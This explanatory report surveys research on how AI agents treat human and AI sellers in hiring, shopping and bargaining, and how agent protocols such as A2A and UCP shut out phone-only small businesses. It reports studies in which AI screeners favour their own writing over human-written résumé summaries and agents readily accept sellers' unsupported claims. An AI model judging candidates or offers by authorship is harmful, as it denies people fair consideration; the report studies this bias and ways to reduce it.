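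Most models also gave up some accuracy for the human's enjoyment, but the stakes affected their choices much more than people's. At low stakes, 17 of the 21 models weighed enjoyment more heavily than people did. At high stakes, people's exchange rate rose to 6.11, while 11 models had rates above 20. The smallest accuracy gap in the experiment was 5 points, so at a rate above 20 even the highest enjoyment score could not make up for that gap. Three models, including GPT-6.1-Sol, always chose the more accurate worker at high stakes.

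An agent that knows a person is behind an offer may thus give some weight to that person's interests, mainly when little depends on the result. But a managing agent has a reason to care about its own staff, while a buyer's agent works for the buyer. The experiment does not show how much a buyer's agent would concede to a stranger who sells repairs.

### When people do the choosing

People treat AI counterparts worse than human ones. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over 12 points, for ten rounds. Any two players could agree on a split and leave out the third. Each player saw the others labeled "Human" or "AI", but every player was a person, so the labels cannot have reflected any difference in skill.

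In groups with both labels, players labeled AI earned £0.725 per round and players labeled human £0.879, a gap of about 18%. Most of the gap came from AI-labeled players getting smaller shares when they were included in the final agreement, rather than from being left out. They were included in 83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for players labeled human. When human-labeled players faced one opponent with each label, their opening offers averaged 3.3 points to the opponent labeled human and 2.4 to the one labeled AI. Players labeled AI, who didn't know their own label, made almost the same distinction.

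Godazgar and colleagues told some groups that the AI players acted independently and others that the AI players acted for a person. The gap was £0.160 when the AI players were described as independent and £0.148 when they were described as acting for a person. A firm that bargains through an agent could therefore face nearly the full penalty, even though its staff depend on the proceeds. The test was not precise enough to rule out a modest benefit from mentioning the people behind the agent.

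### What disclosure and hiding would do for the four sellers

Honest labels help the unaided repairer but still leave them far behind. If the calculated figures for GPT-4's product descriptions hold for repair adverts, the unaided repairer would win 11% of an agent's choices against a rival with an AI-written advert when neither is labeled, and 20% when both are labeled truthfully. If the rival falsely claims that a person wrote its advert, both adverts carry the same label, so neither gains an advantage from it and the unaided repairer's share falls back to 11%.

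The repairer who writes with AI help does best not to disclose it, since unlabeled AI prose keeps its whole advantage. If a marketplace requires disclosure, "written with AI help" could hurt the seller much less than "written by AI", judging by the stories that Rospocher and colleagues used. It is also the more accurate label for this seller.

A firm that uses an AI agent has two things to disclose: whether AI wrote its advert and whether its negotiator is an AI. Labeling the advert as AI-written probably hurts the firm if the buyer's agent reads the label. Disclosing an AI negotiator could help with a weak model that favors other AIs, but should make little difference with a model that reasons or checks records. If a human buyer takes over the bargaining, the firm can expect lower offers.

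The AI seller has the most to gain from hiding that it is an AI, because it can't point to a human author or to staff. Its incentive to pass as human is strongest with human buyers, and buyers' agents that mark down AI authorship add to it. A seller's own statement about its identity is weak evidence, yet models tend to accept such statements. In one of the tests by Soffer and colleagues, one unsupported sentence calling the seven participants "safety-aligned" raised the adoption of their wrong answer from 13.3% to 19.6%. Disclosure would need a check that the seller can't fake, such as a marketplace that verifies who runs each business. The unaided repairer needs this most, because the fair treatment that Wang and colleagues observed depends on the agent being sure that the other party is human.

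A marketplace could instead hide authorship from the buyer's agent. Removing the labels removes attribution bias in both directions but not the preference for machine prose, so the repairer who writes without AI would be worse off than with honest labels. The marketplace would therefore also have to remove differences in wording. In the test with research proposals, a model that was not among the judges rewrote all 90 in a common style before they were scored. A marketplace could do the same with adverts, or give the agent only a list of facts such as price, dates and warranty. It would then pay for the rewriting, and no seller would have to pay the gate tax. But the rewriting might lose the exact details that can make a human advert more informative.

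Hiding the labels also has a drawback for owners, since some would rather give their money to a local repairer than to software. An agent can respect that wish without letting labels distort its view of quality if it compares the offers before it sees who is selling. Soffer and colleagues similarly recommend that each agent in a group commit to an answer before it sees anyone else's. In the repair example, the agent would rank the four offers on the facts alone, then learn who the sellers are and apply any preference its owner has stated, such as paying up to 10 dollars more for a person.

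## Hiring, shopping and bargaining

A model's preference for one text over another loses someone a job or a sale only if the preference persists when the model also sees other evidence, and only if there are more good candidates than places. Hiring is a natural place to test this because firms now use language models to shortlist applicants.

### Résumés with a new summary

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang) used 2,245 résumés that job seekers in 24 occupations had written before generative AI became common. Nine language models each wrote a new summary for the top of every résumé, leaving the jobs, education and skills unchanged. Each model then acted as a screener, comparing a candidate's own summary with the one it had written for the same candidate, in random order, and choosing the stronger résumé.

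The larger models showed a self-preference of 67% to 82%. That figure is easy to misread as the share of choices that went to the model's own text. It is that share, p, minus the share that went to the human text:

self-preference = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

A self-preference of 82% therefore means that the model picked its own summary 91% of the time.

Better writing could explain some of this preference, so the researchers used a regression to adjust for differences between the two summaries in each pair in length, tone, grammar, word choice and similarity to the rest of the résumé. The table shows the preference that remained, calculated from the published coefficients. For the last column, the models polished the candidate's own summary instead of writing a new one.

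| Screener | Self-preference, new summary | Share of choices for its own new summary | Self-preference, polished summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 91% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 89% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78% | 89% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 86% | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 84% | 54% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 67% | 83% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 64% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12% | 56% | 3% |
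| Llama 3.2 1B | −1% | 49% | −6% |

The polished summaries are a fairer test than the new ones. A model writing a new summary had read the whole résumé, but the screener saw only the two summaries. In one published example, the candidate's summary mentions a friendly attitude and a wish to work in customer service, while GPT-4o's lists a degree, two languages and experience as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. A screener that knows nothing else about the candidate has good reason to prefer GPT-4o's version. The instructions for polishing a summary forbade adding or removing facts. GPT-4o's self-preference then fell from 82% to 49%, but it still picked its own version about three times out of four.

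The researchers also hired 18 people to compare summaries without knowing who wrote them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries even where these annotators preferred the human-written one. Only three annotators judged each type of comparison, so this check is limited by its small panel, as was the one by Laurito and colleagues.

The models did not consistently prefer their own summaries to those of other models. After adjusting for quality, DeepSeek-V3 favored its own text by 12 points over GPT-4o's and by 15.5 points over Llama's. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own by about 18 points, and Llama had no clear preference. Measured against human annotators' judgments, none of the three showed a statistically significant preference for its own text over another model's. An applicant to a firm that screens with GPT-4o might do better using DeepSeek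 than GPT-4o. Using a capable model seems to matter more than guessing which one the employer uses, although the study did not test how a screener chooses between a human summary and one by a different model.

### A shortlist of four

To estimate how the preference would affect applicants, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists. In each run they drew five candidates from one occupation and entered each of them twice, once with the human summary and once with the screener's own. The screener then had to pick four of the ten summaries. The researchers ran this 30 times for each of the 24 occupations, with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B as screeners.

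If the screener had no preference, each kind of summary would take two of the four places on average. The researchers report that candidates who used the screener's model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture and car repair. They don't say how they calculated these percentages, so 60% could mean that the chance was 1.6 times as high or 60 percentage points higher, which would give very different shortlists.

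| Reading | Places for AI summaries | Places for human summaries | Chance for each AI entry | Chance for each human entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 2.0 | 2.0 | 40% | 40% |
| 23%, as a ratio | 2.2 | 1.8 | 44% | 36% |
| 60%, as a ratio | 2.5 | 1.5 | 49% | 31% |
| 23 points, as a gap | 2.6 | 1.4 | 52% | 29% |
| 60 points, as a gap | 3.5 | 0.5 | 70% | 10% |

Elsewhere in the study, the researchers measure bias as a gap between selection rates, which supports the reading in the last two rows. On that reading, the five human-written summaries in an occupation at the top of the range would together get one place in every two shortlists. On the milder reading, a candidate who writes without AI help loses about a fifth of their chance of selection.

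The simulation leaves out the differences that usually separate applicants. Each candidate competed against a copy of themselves, and the screener saw no work history. In a real applicant pool, ten more years of experience could outweigh a better summary.

### An instruction and a vote

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they instructed the screener not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written a résumé. In the second, they took a majority vote among the screener and two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, which had shown little self-preference.

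| Screener | Self-preference before | With the instruction | With the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The researchers summarize the reductions as 17% to 63%, but Llama's drop from 79% to 23% is a reduction of 71%. The instruction costs nothing, yet it barely helped with DeepSeek-V3. The vote worked on all three, but part of its success would come from any two voters who choose at random. Suppose the screener picks the AI summary with probability p and the other two voters flip coins. The coins agree on the AI summary a quarter of the time and on the human one a quarter of the time. The screener decides the rest:

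chance that the panel picks the AI summary = 1/4 + p/2

For GPT-4o, p is 91%, so the panel would pick the AI summary about 70% of the time and the self-preference would fall from 82% to 41%. The coins would also make the panel worse at picking good candidates. If a screener picks the stronger of two candidates 90% of the time on its own, the panel would do so only 70% of the time.

The small models may be little better than chance at picking the stronger candidate. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, had small models score invented candidates whose relative strength was known. Llama 3.2 3B gave the stronger candidate the higher score in only 55% of pairs. Xu and colleagues' test could not detect such a loss of accuracy, because both résumés in each pair described the same person. An employer should test the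 vote on candidates of different strength before adopting it.

Chen and Xiao also found that small screeners are unstable. They wrote five versions of each candidate's résumé with the same facts, including a longer one, one polished in the style of an AI and one with layout errors. They then compared candidates in pairs, with both résumés in the same version. Changing the version reversed the ranking, or created or broke a tie, in 29% to 46% of comparisons, depending on the model. The best screener, Llama 3.1 8B, ranked the stronger candidate higher in 78% of pairs but still changed 30% of its decisions. These changes help some candidates and hurt others, so they are not a bias toward AI text, but an applicant can lose a place because of them just as easily.

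### When the screener also sees the CV

A cover letter usually arrives with a CV, and the CV weakens the effect of the letter's wording. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write a cover letter for each of 500 candidates, 50 for each of ten real job adverts. Nine of the models then scored every application from 1 to 10, once from the CV alone, once from the letter alone and once from both.

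When screeners saw only the letter, they scored letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.45 points above the average letter for the same candidate. Letters by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs on a laptop for free, scored 0.53 points below average. Once the screeners also saw the CV, no writer's letters scored more than 0.12 points above average, and GPT-4o-mini's went from 0.44 points above to 0.05 below. Xu and colleagues' results for summaries alone may therefore overstate the effect on a complete application.

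The remaining advantage can change who gets an interview. For each screener, Pagan and colleagues ranked the 50 candidates for a job by their CVs and called the top 25 strong. They then gave the strong candidates letters written by one model and the weaker candidates letters written by another, and counted how many strong candidates fell out of the top 25.

Some candidates change places even when everyone uses the same model, because a letter adds both information and noise. This displaced about 8% of the strong candidates, or two out of 25. In the worst pairing, where Llama 3.1 8B wrote the strong candidates' letters and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote the weaker candidates' letters, the choice of model displaced another 7.3%, or 1.8 of the 25, for a total of about four. With some individual screeners, the choice of model displaced as many as 3.2 of the 25.

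Measurable features explained most of the difference. Screeners gave higher scores to letters that closely matched the job advert and, to a lesser degree, to letters that were easier to read. After accounting for such features, which model wrote the letter explained almost nothing more. This suggests that people who write without AI could easily improve their scores by addressing the advert's terms point by point.

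This experiment included no human-written letters. Pagan and colleagues expect applicants who use no AI to lose more than users of weak models, but they base this on studies in which screeners saw much less than a full application.

### What happened on a freelancing market

Job seekers can gain from AI writing even when no AI screens their applications. Xu and colleagues cite a field study by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton in which people did the hiring, and software that helped job seekers write their résumés led to more hires.

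The gain from AI help may not last once everyone has it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) studied freelancers who could have an AI draft their cover letters. Most sent the draft with few changes, though the same worker did better on applications they spent longer editing. As AI letters spread, employers learned less from them and paid more attention to a freelancer's past work on the platform. Galdin and Silbert, cited by Pagan and colleagues, estimate that employers on Freelancer.com hired high-ability workers 19% less often once AI had made well-written applications easy to produce.

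These losses fell on capable people whose good letters no longer set them apart, and the losses didn't depend on any bias toward AI. The employers could turn to past work because the platform recorded it. Newcomers have no such record, and employers in many other labor markets can't check past work as easily.

### One rewritten product listing

A shopping agent normally sees a price, a star rating and reviews along with the listing's wording. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured how much the wording matters when agents also see this other information. They built a mock online shop with eight Amazon listings in each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then shopped there on behalf of a typical person.

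For each category, an agent made 200 purchases while the researchers shuffled the positions of the listings. They picked one product at random from those that had sold at least once. An AI working for its seller received the page, the product's features and every competitor's share of sales, and rewrote the description without inventing features. The agent then made 200 more purchases, with the listings shuffled into the same orders as before.

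The rewritten product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. The gains came mainly from six of the 24 combinations of agent and category, and the change was not statistically significant in the other 18.

| Agent | Product | Gain in share, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Toilet paper | 15.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | iPhone cover | 9.0 |
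| GPT-4.1 | Mousepad | 21.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Office lamp | 16.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | iPhone cover | 23.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Toothpaste | 9.0 |

If the averages weight the categories equally, the other six products for each agent moved by about one point or less on average. So a seller who pays for one rewrite will probably see no change but has a small chance of a large gain.

The experiment also makes it possible to put a price on wording. Allouah and colleagues estimated how strongly each agent reacts to price by changing prices at random. In their model, a higher price cancels a gain in share when:

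price after ÷ price before = (odds of sale after ÷ odds of sale before)^(1/b)

Here b is the agent's sensitivity to price, about 1.6 for Claude and GPT-4.1 and 2.2 for Gemini. With GPT-4.1, a product that starts with an even one-eighth share (12.5%) and gains the average amount rises to 18.1%, which multiplies its odds of being chosen by 1.55. The seller could then charge 31% more and keep the original share. The same calculation gives 15% for Claude and 19% for Gemini. On a $30 lamp, these premiums range from $4.50 to $9.30.

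This is the closest evidence we have of how much a biased agent would overpay, the d in Becker's theory. But it doesn't measure bias toward AI text, because the rewriting AI had information on which competitors were selling well, and no human copywriter rewrote the listings with the same information. AI may also have written some of the original listings.

Other things on the page affected the agents' choices as much or more. Moving a listing from the bottom row to the top row offset about a doubling of the price with Claude and GPT-4.1, and a 17% increase with Gemini. A badge marking the product as the shop's overall pick offset a price increase of between 65% and 138%. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce its effect.

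A seller who does not rewrite their listing loses little if only one competitor does. With GPT-4.1, the average gain of 5.6 points comes from the seven other listings, which lose about 0.8 points each. If all seven competitors rewrote their listings and each gained the same appeal, the remaining seller's share would fall by a third, from 12.5% to 8.4%. If that seller also rewrote, all eight would return to 12.5%, and each would have paid the gate tax without gaining any share.

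### Answering first

In online shops, agents choose among offers already on the page, but a contractor must first reply to a request, and the speed of that reply may matter more than its content. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, ask questions, receive proposals and pay, while other agents answer for the businesses.

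Customers' agents mostly took the first proposal they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time, and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, choosing the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. In some tests, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first proposal.

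The researchers suspect that the agents take the first acceptable offer instead of comparing offers. If so, a lower price that arrives late doesn't help the business that offers it. The order of the search results mattered much less. Most of the stronger models chose evenly among three identical businesses, regardless of where each business appeared in the list.

Most models contacted only a few businesses, even when the search returned many, so some businesses never got the chance to respond. Longer lists of results also led to worse purchases. When the search returned 100 results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

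If a repairer reads messages only between jobs and so always answers third, an agent like GPT-4.1 in the mildest case would give them 13% of bookings instead of a third, and the more extreme agents would give them almost none. This is an inference, because agents ran every business in the simulation, and the businesses and customers were invented. But the disadvantage doesn't depend on a preference for AI, and the customer's agent could remove it by collecting proposals until a fixed time, such as the end of the day, and then comparing them.

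### The stronger agent

An agent's skill at bargaining also affects the price. In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, recruited 69 of its employees to trade their own belongings through agents, with a budget of $100 each. *Project Deal* (2026) reports that Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and their agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack without consulting them. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

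Those deals came from a market in which every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. The company ran three other versions of the market at the same time for comparison. In two, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

People with an Opus agent completed about two more deals than people with a Haiku agent. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so the weaker model cost its owner around 12% or 13% on a typical item. In one case, a buyer got the same broken bicycle for $38 from a Haiku seller and $65 from an Opus seller. Anthropic says these estimates could be inflated if the stronger agents also found better opportunities.

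The employees with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. Participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05 on a scale where 4 means fair to both parties. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could be due to chance. One reason may be that people see their own deal but not the price a better agent would have got.

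Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on whether items sold or on prices, once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave such instructions. The volunteers were colleagues trading in a friendly market, so the result might differ with tougher counterparts.

Project Deal is evidence of a gap between owners of strong and weak agents. Because agents handled every trade, it does not show whether a person bargaining without one would do worse than Haiku, better than Opus, or somewhere in between.

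### People and models in the same game

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave people and models the same bargaining task, although not against each other. In groups of three, 216 people traded colored chips for real money. Each player started with ten chips of each color. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player privately valued the other colors at between 10 cents and a dollar a chip. Players took turns proposing swaps, and each had three turns. Groups of models then played games with the same starting conditions.

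A group's surplus is the total value its members gain from trading. In the three-color version of the game, human groups captured 59% of the largest possible surplus and GPT-4o groups 62%, a negligible difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse, at 42% to 45% across versions. A statistical program written for this game did best, at 74% to 80%. Qian and colleagues tried two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but neither could reliably propose valid trades.

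Two deals can produce the same total gain but divide it very differently. Suppose two players both value green chips at 50 cents, but the first values blue chips at 20 cents and the second values them at 90 cents. If the first player trades five blue chips for five green ones, the first gains $1.50 and the second $2.00. If the first asks for only three green chips, the first gains 50 cents and the second $3.00. The total is $3.50 both times, so the two deals score the same on the surplus measure.

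GPT-4o tended to make more generous offers, sometimes giving up as many as five chips for each one it requested. When it played with copies of itself, it lost little overall by doing this, because the others were generous too. People mostly proposed swaps of equal numbers of chips. The statistical program requested more chips than it offered, and the other players often refused.

If GPT-4o had played against people, they would probably have benefited from its generosity. They might even have bargained harder, as Qian and colleagues expect people to do once they learn that a counterpart gives in easily. In the study by Godazgar and colleagues, people already made lower opening offers to opponents labeled AI. A firm whose agent concedes like GPT-4o could therefore lose money to a human-run firm, whereas a fast or skilled agent would put people at a disadvantage.

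## Protocols and networks that expect machine participants

A repairer has no chance with a buyer's agent that can't find or contact them, even if the agent has no preference for AI. For example, an agent that looks for sellers only through an agent protocol won't find a repairer who has only a phone number. A dull advert or a slow reply is less of a handicap, because the repairer still has some chance with each customer.

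Protocols can keep a seller out through eligibility, cost or pace. The owner of a channel may admit only businesses it has approved. A channel may be open to anyone but require software that a small firm can't afford to build or run. Or the buyer's agent may wait only seconds for an answer when the seller's staff need hours. Paying for the software doesn't get a seller approved, and it doesn't let a repairer answer messages in the middle of a repair.

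### How one agent gives work to another

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard that lets one agent hand a task to another. Google released it in April 2025 and gave it two months later to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open software projects. Version 1.0, the first stable version, came out in March 2026. In August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), also part of the Linux Foundation, which announced the move in *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026).

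Suppose the owner's agent uses A2A to approach the repair firm that has its own agent. The firm must first publish an Agent Card, a file that describes its agent in a form other software can read. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the entries below. The repair firm's answers are invented.

| Entry | What the repair firm might put |
|---|---|
| Name and description | A repair service for washing machines and dryers |
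| Version | 1.0.0 |
| Interfaces | The web address where the firm's software takes messages, the message format and the protocol version |
| Capabilities | Whether the software can send live updates |
| Input and output formats | Plain text |
| Skills | "Book a repair", with an identifier, a description and keywords |

Once the service is live, the address on its card must be a secure web address, not a phone number. A buyer's agent reads the skills on the card when it decides whether to send work, according to *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers by Ghumare (2026), which compares the examples listed there to product copy. If agents prefer machine-written adverts, they may also prefer machine-written cards.

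The card is usually at a fixed location on the firm's website, where the owner's agent can fetch it if it already has the site's address. The agent can also search a registry, which is a catalog of cards, or the owner can enter the card's location by hand. The A2A Protocol's *Agent Discovery in A2A* describes these three routes and leaves the rules for joining a registry to whoever runs it. Anyone with a website can publish a card without permission, but a registry's operator can refuse to list it.

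With the card in hand, the exchange runs as follows:

1. The owner's agent sends a message, for example that the machine won't drain and that Tuesday or Wednesday would suit.
2. The firm's agent either answers at once or opens a task with its own identification number.
3. The task moves from "submitted" to "working" and ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected.
4. The firm's agent returns the result, such as a booking confirmation.

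If the firm needs to know which floor the machine is on, its agent sets the task to "input required". The task pauses until the owner's agent replies with the same task number, either from what it already knows or after checking with the owner. A separate state covers cases where the buyer must first prove its identity.

In both pauses, the task is waiting for the buyer's side. No state means that the seller's staff are still deciding, so a task waiting for a repairer to check the calendar stays at "working". A2A requires software to receive the message, but a person can write the answer instead of an AI. The standard treats each agent as a closed box, so the buyer's agent sees only the card, the task and its state. A small program could forward each message to a repairer's phone as a text and send back whatever the repairer types. The specification lists support for long tasks with people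 in the loop as a design goal.

The pace barrier depends on a setting that the buyer's side controls. By default, the call that sends the message stays open until the task ends or pauses. Ghumare considers this sensible for a five-second answer but bad for a twenty-minute job, because the connection may time out. The buyer's agent can instead have the call return immediately, then check back later, listen for live updates or leave an address for notices. A repairer could then have all day to reply, whereas under the default, one who answers by text message would often be too late, even apart from the advantage that Bansal and colleagues found for whoever replies first.

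### Who publishes an Agent Card

More than 150 organizations, including Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft, Salesforce and SAP, support the A2A protocol, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation reports that A2A is used in supply chains, in financial services and on phones. For instance, Huawei's assistant Celia uses it to pass tasks to the agents inside apps. In these examples, the companies on both sides arranged the connection beforehand, so they are little evidence of whether a stranger's agent could find a local business.

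Agent cards are rare on the open web. In *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, Lane (2026) checked 22,341 web hosts from a catalog of companies that offer interfaces for other software. Of these, 20,185 answered, and 65 providers (about 0.3%) served a card. Such companies sell to programmers and have good reason to publish a card early, so the share among repairers, plumbers and restaurants is probably lower.

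Lane judged only 10 of the 65 cards valid, but that count is uncertain. Lane's list of errors includes having an entry named "supportedInterfaces", which version 1.0 requires, and lacking a web address at the top level of the card, although version 1.0 moved the address into that entry. Some of the 55 rejected cards may therefore be correct, and some of the 10 accepted ones out of date. Other faults, such as a list of skills in the wrong format, would make a card invalid under either version. Fifteen cards were also at an older location, where current software won't find them.

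An August 2026 audit on the site veda.ng found no cards on the 28 large consumer and business websites it checked. The audit couldn't detect private connections, which may account for most of the use. Developers had downloaded the main A2A package for Python about 14 million times in the previous 30 days, though automated systems account for an unknown share of that. The audit suggests that big firms hold back because attackers could trick a public agent that can take actions, and because many companies would rather have customers use the company's own assistant than let outside assistants connect.

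So far, then, missing a card costs a small repairer almost nothing, because the large firms don't have one either.

### Selling through ChatGPT

Shopping protocols have stricter entry requirements than A2A because they involve payments. According to Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*, the payment company created the standard of that name with OpenAI and Meta. The standard covers the steps from browsing a catalog to paying, and ChatGPT was the first AI product to use it.

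According to its website, the Agentic Commerce Protocol is an open standard that any business may implement, but each AI platform decides which businesses to list, and sellers must apply to appear in ChatGPT. Only approved partners may supply product data, according to *Agentic Commerce*, OpenAI's documentation for sellers. A seller could therefore implement the protocol correctly and still be ineligible. The protocol also has no mechanism yet for AI platforms to discover sellers on their own, according to its website, so a seller can't count on another platform finding it.

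To take orders inside ChatGPT, a seller must provide:

- a product feed, which is a data file of prices, stock, descriptions and delivery options that the seller refreshes at least daily;
- web addresses where its system opens, changes and completes an order, and returns the new total, tax and delivery options after every change;
- automatic notices when an order's status changes;
- logs from tests of each step, including a declined card, an item that has sold out and a request that arrives twice.

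When the shopper presses "Buy", the seller's own system accepts or declines the order, charges the card and handles any refund. People can pack the parcel and deal with complaints, but in practice the checkout needs software throughout, because they can't work out the tax by hand while a shopper waits in the chat window.

The product format suits goods better than services. Every order has a delivery address and one chosen delivery option. Every item also needs a price before the shopper sees it, but a repairer usually quotes a price after hearing what is wrong.

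### A checkout with a way out for the buyer

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) has a similar scope and broader backing. Google and Shopify, which runs online stores for merchants, have permanent seats on its governing council, and Stripe joined them in April 2026. UCP's *Announcements* (2026) lists four dated versions, from January 11 to August 25, and expert groups for food, lodging and payments.

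A seller takes part by publishing a profile at a fixed location on its website. According to Google's guide for sellers, the profile lists the functions the seller supports, its web endpoints, its payment methods and the public keys others can use to check that a message came from the seller. The seller also needs a checkout system that answers requests from the buyer's software.

Under UCP's *Checkout Capability*, the checkout system must be deterministic, meaning the same request always leads to the same result. This rules out both a repairer who sets prices case by case and a language model that improvises them. An AI seller would have to use an ordinary program for checkout, just as a human-run firm would. The requirement favors businesses with conventional software, whether or not they use AI.

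A human buyer must normally confirm the order by hand, on a screen that an AI agent does not control. If the seller needs something the protocol can't carry, such as a choice of delivery time, or wants the buyer to review an expensive order, the checkout changes to "requires escalation". The seller must then supply a link to its own page where the buyer can finish. A checkout stays open for six hours unless the seller sets another limit, which gives the buyer time to return.

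The seller gets no equivalent. UCP has no status that means "the owner of the shop will answer this evening".

### Paying without being there

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers payments that an agent may make while its owner is asleep. The buyer consents in a signed digital record, which UCP and AP2 call a mandate, and the seller receives it as proof. With the AP2 extension, a UCP checkout no longer needs the buyer's final confirmation. The Linux Foundation counted more than 60 payment and finance organizations supporting AP2 in April 2026. Google Cloud and PayPal combine AP2 with A2A, so that the buyer's and seller's agents discuss products and prices through A2A and handle authorization through AP2.

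Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, addresses a different problem, which is that many shops block automated visitors because some are used for fraud. An approved shopping agent signs its requests to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature before letting the agent continue. The protocol restricts which agents are eligible, not which sellers, and people can keep shopping on the same website as before.

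| Protocol | Who may take part | What the seller must run | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Any business, but ChatGPT lists only approved ones | Product feed, checkout system and order notices | Press "Buy"; fulfill orders and handle complaints |
| Universal Commerce Protocol | Any business that can publish a profile | Profile and a deterministic checkout system | Confirm the order, or finish it on the seller's page |
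| Agent Payments Protocol | Sellers and payment firms that support it | Software that can check the buyer's signed consent | Give consent in advance |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Agents that Visa has approved | A website that can check agents' signatures | Shop on the same website without an agent |

All four are designed so that a buyer can authorize a purchase and someone is accountable for it. None requires a way for a seller without software to receive an order.

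### A phone-only repair shop

Take a one-person repair shop that accepts bookings by phone and keeps them in a paper diary. An agent that buys through UCP would need the following from it:

| Step | What the agent needs | What the shop has |
|---|---|---|
| Find the shop | A profile on the shop's website | No website |
| See what it sells | An item with a fixed price | A quote after hearing about the fault |
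| Open a checkout | A program that returns the total | A person on the phone |
| Agree on a time | Data from the shop, or a page where the buyer can choose | A paper diary |
| Finish | A confirmation email | A spoken "see you Tuesday" |

The shop drops out at the first step, and the agent never learns its prices or its record. A basic website would not help, since the agent would find no profile on it. Even with a profile, the shop would drop out at the second step unless it changed what it sells. It could offer an inspection visit at a fixed price of, say, $60 and quote for the repair after seeing the machine.

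An intermediary can take over much of this. Shopify hosts the profile at the store's own address, and its storefronts began to support the August version of UCP when it appeared, without merchants changing their integrations. This spares merchants the kind of maintenance that the 15 companies with Agent Cards at an outdated location had not done. Stripe has a similar service that handles checkout and payment for purchases by agents. The seller needs a Stripe account, a catalog it can export as a file and a way to fulfill orders. The service covers the United States, Canada and some European countries, so a repairer in Brazil or Japan still faces the eligibility barrier.

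Neither service can quote for a repair or check a paper diary. If two agents buy the same inspection slot, the repairer has to call one of the buyers back. To prevent this, the shop would need an online calendar connected to the checkout. A draft UCP standard for hotel bookings, published in September 2026, begins to address the problem for hotels by including live prices and availability. UCP's announcements mention no group doing the same for repairs or other local services.

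An intermediary's fee depends on where the buyer completes the purchase. The Keyword reported in March 2026 that OpenAI took 4% of sales completed in ChatGPT's own checkout, on top of Shopify's usual transaction fees, while Google charged nothing extra for purchases in Gemini and its AI search. On a $60 inspection that leaves the repairer $6 after travel and time, a 4% fee is $2.40, or 40% of the profit. A sale completed on the shop's own page should avoid that fee.

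A repairer can pay the gate tax once, for a better advert, but a platform that stands between the shop and buyers' agents can charge for every booking. It can also raise the price once most bookings come through it.

### How many merchants and purchases

Lists of supporters are a poor guide to how much is sold through these channels. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, its purchase button in ChatGPT, with Shopify as a partner. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back* says that by March 2026, news reports put the number of Shopify merchants selling through it at about a dozen, while Shopify gave a figure closer to 30. Shopify has millions of merchants, so even the higher figure is less than 0.003% of them.

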